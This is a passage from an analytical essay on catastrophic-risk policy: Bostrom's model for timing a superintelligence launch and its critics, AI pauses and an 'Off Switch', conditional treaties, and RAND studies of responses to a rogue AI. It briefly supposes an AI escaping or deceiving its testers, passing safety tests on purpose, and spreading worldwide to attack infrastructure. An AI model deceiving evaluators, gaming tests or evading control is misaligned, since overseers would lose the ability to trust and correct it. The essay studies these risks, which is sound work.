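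Nobody could build this system after the discovery, because the lead time might be only hours or days. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and keeping it in "standby mode", without using its full powers. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", in which an oppressive government would only have to switch the system on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

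Under Ord's definition, a global tyranny that nobody could escape is itself an existential catastrophe, so the risk of creating one should be weighed against the threat the system is meant to prevent. If a standby system had a 0.1% chance each year of leading to permanent tyranny, the risk over a century would be about 9.5%. The system would have to prevent more risk than that to be worth having. A standby system is also hard to leave unused, because its operators can't be sure it works unless they practise watching real people.

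Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system operates. But this gives each party a veto. If each of five parties has a 95% chance of agreeing in time in a real emergency, all five will agree in only 77% of cases. Requiring any four of the five raises this to 98%, while a would-be tyrant would still have to win over four of them.

Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny. This is possible, but a panicking government would then also have a finished system to use. Bostrom does not claim to have settled whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. One reader, commenting on the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, defends him on this point against the charge that he offers a cure for everything.

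The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but is very reluctant to accept such a regime. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems have little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. Nobody has yet shown that such guarantees are possible, and the case for building the full system is weak until someone does. Meanwhile, governments can take narrower measures that Bostrom also recommends, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the people who work with them.

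### Standing down

*Permanent Emergency* notes that constitutions contain far more about how emergencies begin than about how they must end. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* cites Egypt's state of emergency, which lasted from 1981 to 2012. President Truman declared one in the United States in 1950 because of the fighting in Korea. A later government used it to justify sending troops to Vietnam, and it remained in force until 1976. The economist Robert Higgs describes this as a ratchet effect, in which governments gain powers in a crisis and never give all of them back.

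Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, studied how quickly countries restored civil liberties and the quality of their institutions after 850 emergencies. A fair share did so very rapidly, but the return took longer where the constitution gave the government more power. Limiting emergency powers at the start is therefore safer than relying on ending them later.

Very rigid time limits can fail too. Poland allows only one extension of an emergency, whatever the circumstances. Ackerman thinks this invites governments to break the law, because a government that still faces a real danger will probably ignore the limit.

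An unused plan also needs an expiry date, since the risk of holding it builds up every year. A legislature could authorize a stockpile for five years at a time and require a larger majority at each renewal. People who do not work for the program should review it, because its staff could lose their jobs if it ended. The reviewers should make new estimates of both the threat and the risk of holding the plan, as well as checking that the equipment still works.

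But an expiry date can tempt officials to use the plan while they still have it. To reduce this temptation, the law could require them to dismantle the plan in stages, starting with its most dangerous parts and keeping the designs and trained staff. Reducing a stockpile to a tested prototype, for example, would lower the risk of holding the plan without forcing people to start from nothing if the threat returned. Letting inspectors from rival countries watch the dismantling may also reassure their governments.

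Some orders can be withdrawn after they are given. In 1976 officials stopped the swine flu vaccinations within weeks of finding the side effect. If stopping does little harm, more people can safely have the power to stop a plan than to start it. For example, each of ten governments might have the right to suspend the plan once, for two days, after which a majority would decide whether to resume it. A single government could then make the others reconsider, but it could not block the plan permanently.

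Long-term cooling of the planet needs a different rule, because an abrupt stop could itself be a disaster. Under Ackerman's final threshold of 80%, a minority of 21% could end the program and bring on the warming it had suppressed for decades. When the authority for such a program expires, the program should be phased out slowly. Governments would have to agree on and fund the phase-out before the cooling began.

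## Artificial intelligence as the plan and as the threat

A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, could end many of the dangers that people face, or it could kill everyone. Some writers therefore treat it as a drastic plan and ask when to use it, while others treat it as the threat and want drastic measures ready to stop it. A government might have no way to withdraw a superintelligence after launching it, whereas it can phase out a program to cool the planet, even if that takes decades.

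### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares AI development to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas critics sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Someone with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure diseases and reverse ageing. On this analogy, ordinary mortality is a state risk and launching the AI is a transition risk.

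He first considers a choice between launching the AI at once and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live for another 1,400 years or so. Suppose the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately. It then raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%.

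The figure is so high because the calculation counts every year of life equally, which makes a 3% chance of living 1,400 years worth slightly more than 40 certain years. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. When he gives later years less weight, the best waiting times get longer, but launching early is still best in many cases.

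### How long existing people would wait

If research can make the AI safer, there is a reason to wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people face a yearly death rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and the AI's own risk falls at a rate *r*. They should launch it when that risk is down to

*d* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

This is nearly the same as the earlier rule *d* = λ/(λ + β), which Binder's 2021 model also implies for humanity as a whole. The main difference is that a person's yearly chance of dying, 2.5% on average, replaces humanity's yearly chance of a catastrophe. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19% for existing people, compared with 1% for humanity facing a hazard of 0.1% a year. If the AI's risk started at 20%, existing people would wait less than a year on this reasoning, while humanity as a whole would wait about thirty.

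Existing people would also disagree with one another. By the same formula, someone who expects to live ten more years should accept a risk of about 50%, while someone who expects to live sixty more should accept only about 14%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who tend to have less time left, favours an earlier launch.

He then drops the assumption of steady progress and divides the wait into two phases. In Phase 1, developers cannot yet launch the AI, and safety researchers can study only weaker systems. In Phase 2, the AI is finished but its owners hold it back, so researchers can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts some months or a few years.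 He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In some scenarios it is worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the productive part of Phase 2 sooner. This advice assumes a burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no evidence from a finished AI. If the burst never came, people would have lost years of preparation and would face a dangerous system earlier.

Bostrom also considers what happens if the threat grows during the wait. AI systems slightly weaker than the finished one might spread new weapons or help to start a war. If yearly mortality doubled to 5% at the start of Phase 2, the best pause would be only modestly shorter. The effect is larger in the basic model, where the wait would fall from about nine years to about four if the starting risk were 50%. The pause in the two-phase model is probably less sensitive because the first months of research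 are productive enough to be worth having even in a more dangerous world.

The prospect of longer lives has the opposite effect. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to put off the launch for fifty years, since most of them could still expect to be alive then.

### A policy instead of a date

Researchers can't adjust a fixed pause in response to what they learn during it, so Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. At the start of Phase 2, the AI's chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work lowers the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test. The AI's chance of failing the test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe, so an AI with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time.

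The average risk at the start is 50%. Leaving aside the improvement from the safety work, passing one test would lower this estimate to about 20%, and failing one would raise it to about 80%. The best policy therefore depends on the results, with an early launch if the AI keeps passing and more safety work if it keeps failing. The tests are crude, and Bostrom notes that they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. He also says they are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

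Here, good news about the plan triggers it, whereas a health ministry waits for bad news about the disease. The dangerous mistake is therefore to pass an AI that should have failed. In Bostrom's model, an AI with an 80% risk passes one test in five by luck, but a real one might pass on purpose. If dangerous systems could recognize a test and pass it as often as safe ones, the estimate would stay at 50% however many tests the AI passed.

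### Who counts, and who agreed?

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and leaves those of future generations for later work. This choice is the main reason the threshold is 19% instead of 1%. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) finds it very uncharacteristic of a philosopher whose earlier work helped to found longtermism. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Policymakers may read the paper as advice to hurry, and Bostrom can then answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

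In reply to similar criticism, he has said that he would not endorse this view, all things considered. He regards it as one possible part of a more plausible mixed view, and thinks it is normal in philosophy to examine the parts separately. He also says that governments give very little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

But a government can care less about distant generations than about its own citizens and still care whether humanity goes extinct. Many living people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Suppose someone thinks the end of humanity would be as bad as losing 1,400 years of their own life, and expects humanity to survive without the AI. Their break-even risk is about 49%, not 97%. If they care ten times as much about humanity's survival, it is about 9%. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, because the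 old care about their grandchildren and the young care about their parents. That argument does not apply to people not yet born.

The surgery analogy also leaves out consent, since a patient decides on their own operation while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess is at least as plausible as the assumption that people would accept a 97% risk. A majority vote would still expose some people to a risk they had rejected, and the young could be outvoted by people with less to lose.

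Other critics dispute the benefits, arguing that medical research might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, but says progress has been slow so far. Some critics also fear outcomes worse than death, such as a world in which a few people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's comparison doesn't include such outcomes.

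Doubts about the cure alone do not change his result much. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise left lifespans as they are, the break-even risk would still be 77%. Objections about what people stand to lose can reduce the acceptable risk much further, to a few percent.

### Can anyone hold back a finished AI?

Bostrom's pause requires somebody to own a finished superintelligence and not launch it. Smallpox vaccine can stay in a locked warehouse until it is needed, but a finished AI has to run during the pause so that researchers can study it. The risk of holding it therefore includes the chance that it escapes or deceives the people testing it. A thief could also copy its files without removing anything.

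Theft of advanced AI systems may be hard to prevent. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, describes security at the leading AI companies as relatively weak and thinks they probably can't yet keep out a determined hostile state. Better security could still reduce the number of possible thieves and delay the rest. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more pessimistic. They expect that, without a change of course, adversaries of the United States will steal advanced AI systems before companies can defend them against a state.

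A rival may also build its own. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends naturally when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leading companies are at most a few months ahead, while some of his best pauses last for years. If there were a 2% chance each month that a thief or a rival ended the pause, a six-month pause would have about an 11% chance of ending early, and a two-year pause about 38%.

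Commercial pressure adds to this, because a company that holds back a finished AI earns nothing from it while competitors sell weaker ones. When several companies are at a similar stage, the most optimistic one can decide for all of them by launching, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

A government could impose a longer pause, but Bostrom lists many ways it could do harm. If the pause exempted national security, AI development might move into military projects with less oversight. If only some countries took part, development might move to less careful ones. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making AI advance more suddenly once it ended. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.

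A worldwide ban would close some of these gaps, but it could become permanent, and enforcing it could lead towards a global totalitarian system. Even without a formal ban, the people in charge might postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Fixing an end-point in advance, which Munthe proposes as a remedy for endless research, would help here too.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms, so they do not show that a pause would do more harm than good. They are, however, reasons to prefer a pause that is short, comes late, and includes the main rivals. He suggests that closely matched American and Chinese projects might both suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle.

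### An off switch for AI development

People who see superintelligence mainly as a threat would rather not have a finished system ready to launch. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to continue safely. They accept that this has too little political support today, so their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt" by building what they call an Off Switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere.

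The Off Switch is a saving throw. Using it would delay the benefits of AI, perhaps by decades, and whoever controlled it could abuse it. Barnett and Scher admit that it might serve authoritarian ends, but think careful design and shared enforcement can reduce the danger. Because it would mostly monitor computer chips, it should be less threatening than a standby system that monitors every citizen. Barnett and Scher also think people who doubt the risk of extinction should want the Off Switch, since it could help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous technology.

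Chips are a convenient point of control because training advanced AI takes large numbers of them, they are easy to detect and count, and only a few suppliers make them. But better algorithms may let developers build dangerous AI with fewer chips, and more countries may learn to make their own. If a powerful model has already spread widely, it may be too late to enforce a halt. An Off Switch that would work today could therefore fail in ten years, even if it is maintained.

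A halt would also take time to organize. Barnett and Scher describe an emergency response to any immediate danger, then a pause of months or years, and finally a long moratorium. If American companies had a large lead, the United States could pause alone at first and use the time to negotiate, but with a small lead it would probably have to stop at the same time as China. An agreement on how the two countries would check each other's computing centres is therefore worth preparing before anyone wants a halt.

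They leave open when to press the switch. Their research agenda covers who should have the authority to press it, which AI capabilities should cause alarm, and how to balance false alarms against misses. They suggest several levels of restriction, which fits the threshold rule because a limited and reversible measure needs weaker evidence than a worldwide moratorium.

Some supporters of a halt think it is a mistake to wait for any trigger. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against merely keeping the option open. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. If that is right, holding an Off Switch in reserve is no better than not having one, and governments should use it as soon as they have it.

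### A treaty that leaves its trigger open

Tying restrictions to evidence is already a familiar idea in AI policy. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes "tripwire" capabilities, such as the ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction, that would require a developer to add protections. Developers would not have to add these protections to models without such capabilities. Todd argues for setting such red lines early because people get used to each advance, and an ability that would have alarmed them two years ago soon seems normal.

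Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, applied the idea to countries in a 2024 article for Time. His Conditional AI Safety Treaty would include at least the United States and China. Its members would halt any potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI came too close to escaping human control. Development could continue until then, and the halt would not affect AI built for a single task.

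One objection is that "too close" is too vague to serve as a trigger. Barten calls where to draw the line an "outstanding question" and would leave it to the public AI safety institutes that several countries have set up. For more general AI developed after the halt, he suggests that developers might have to demonstrate a risk of losing control below 0.002% a year, the limit he gives for nuclear reactors. No one could demonstrate that today, because the limit is one chance in 50,000 and expert estimates of the danger from AI differ by many percentage points.

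*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) offers a more definite version. Its proposed treaty would set a threshold for the computation used to train a model, which inspectors can check. Auditors would examine any model above the threshold, along with its developer's security and management, and the safety institutes could order a pause if they judged the risk unacceptable.

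The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the limit on computation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any limit also becomes outdated as algorithms improve, and one proposal would revise it every couple of months.

The judgement is even harder because tests of AI models can be unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can greatly change a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. The UK's AI safety institute says that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A test may also exaggerate the danger, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to design tests by starting from the evidence that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial with non-experts.

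Another proposal in their review would require developers to prove that a model is safe. Unclear evidence would then stop the training, whereas the training would continue if regulators had to prove danger. The likely mistake would be a false alarm rather than a missed danger. For a threat to everyone's survival, requiring proof of safety makes more sense, provided that the pause is easy to reverse.

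A well-defined trigger would still need governments willing to act on it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* treats a conditional slowdown as the most serious version of the case for a pause, but doubts that the world still has the political capacity to stop.

### When the last resort is nearly as bad

If prevention failed, a government might face an AI that had already spread around the world and threatened human survival. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, examines three extreme technical responses. Vermeer chose them because the United States might be able to carry them out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

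Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. Some could cause collateral damage, including the loss of electricity, communications and other essential services across whole countries. One could look like a nuclear attack and provoke a real one. Another might create a second AI that people could not control.

He adds that any plan of this kind must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to keep fighting it. An AI with backup copies and protected machines might recover sooner than a society without power. A government that had crippled its own hospitals and networks would then be worse off than before.

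As a rough illustration, suppose such a measure removed only half of the 50% threat in the running example. Using it would lower total risk only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe was below one in three. If that chance were 40%, using it would raise total risk to 55%. Since nobody can test these measures at full scale, a government might be unable to tell whether the chance was below one in three.

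Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. His study is preliminary and leaves out more local responses, such as cutting off individual data centres, which would do far less harm. These are more promising, but they have to come before the AI has spread. A government that relies on a worldwide last resort may spend too little on the systems that would let it act in time.

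*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also written for RAND, recommends measures, such as greater resilience, that would help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its later options open. Resilience is mostly a harmless backup, so governments can build it without waiting for a trigger.

### Responding before anyone knows who attacked

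Planning also has to allow for mistakes about the cause. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise four times with current and former US officials, policy analysts and other experts, who played the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and similar attacks are under way around the world. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are still spreading.

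The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The players thought they could not prepare to confront China and work closely with it at the same time.

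A trigger based only on damage would therefore be dangerous. A trigger such as "a cyberattack that kills more than twenty people" is easy to check, but acting on it could start a confrontation between the two countries that most need to cooperate. The trigger also has to specify evidence about the cause, and collecting that evidence uses up lead time. Waiting was uncomfortable for the players, and uncertainty about further attacks inclined them towards more aggressive action.

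The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Those steps could begin automatically. But the players also wanted a detailed plan for finding and shutting down infected systems, and said the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities such a plan would need. Smith and colleagues ran only four games, so their results are better evidence of the problems officials would face than of what a real government would do.
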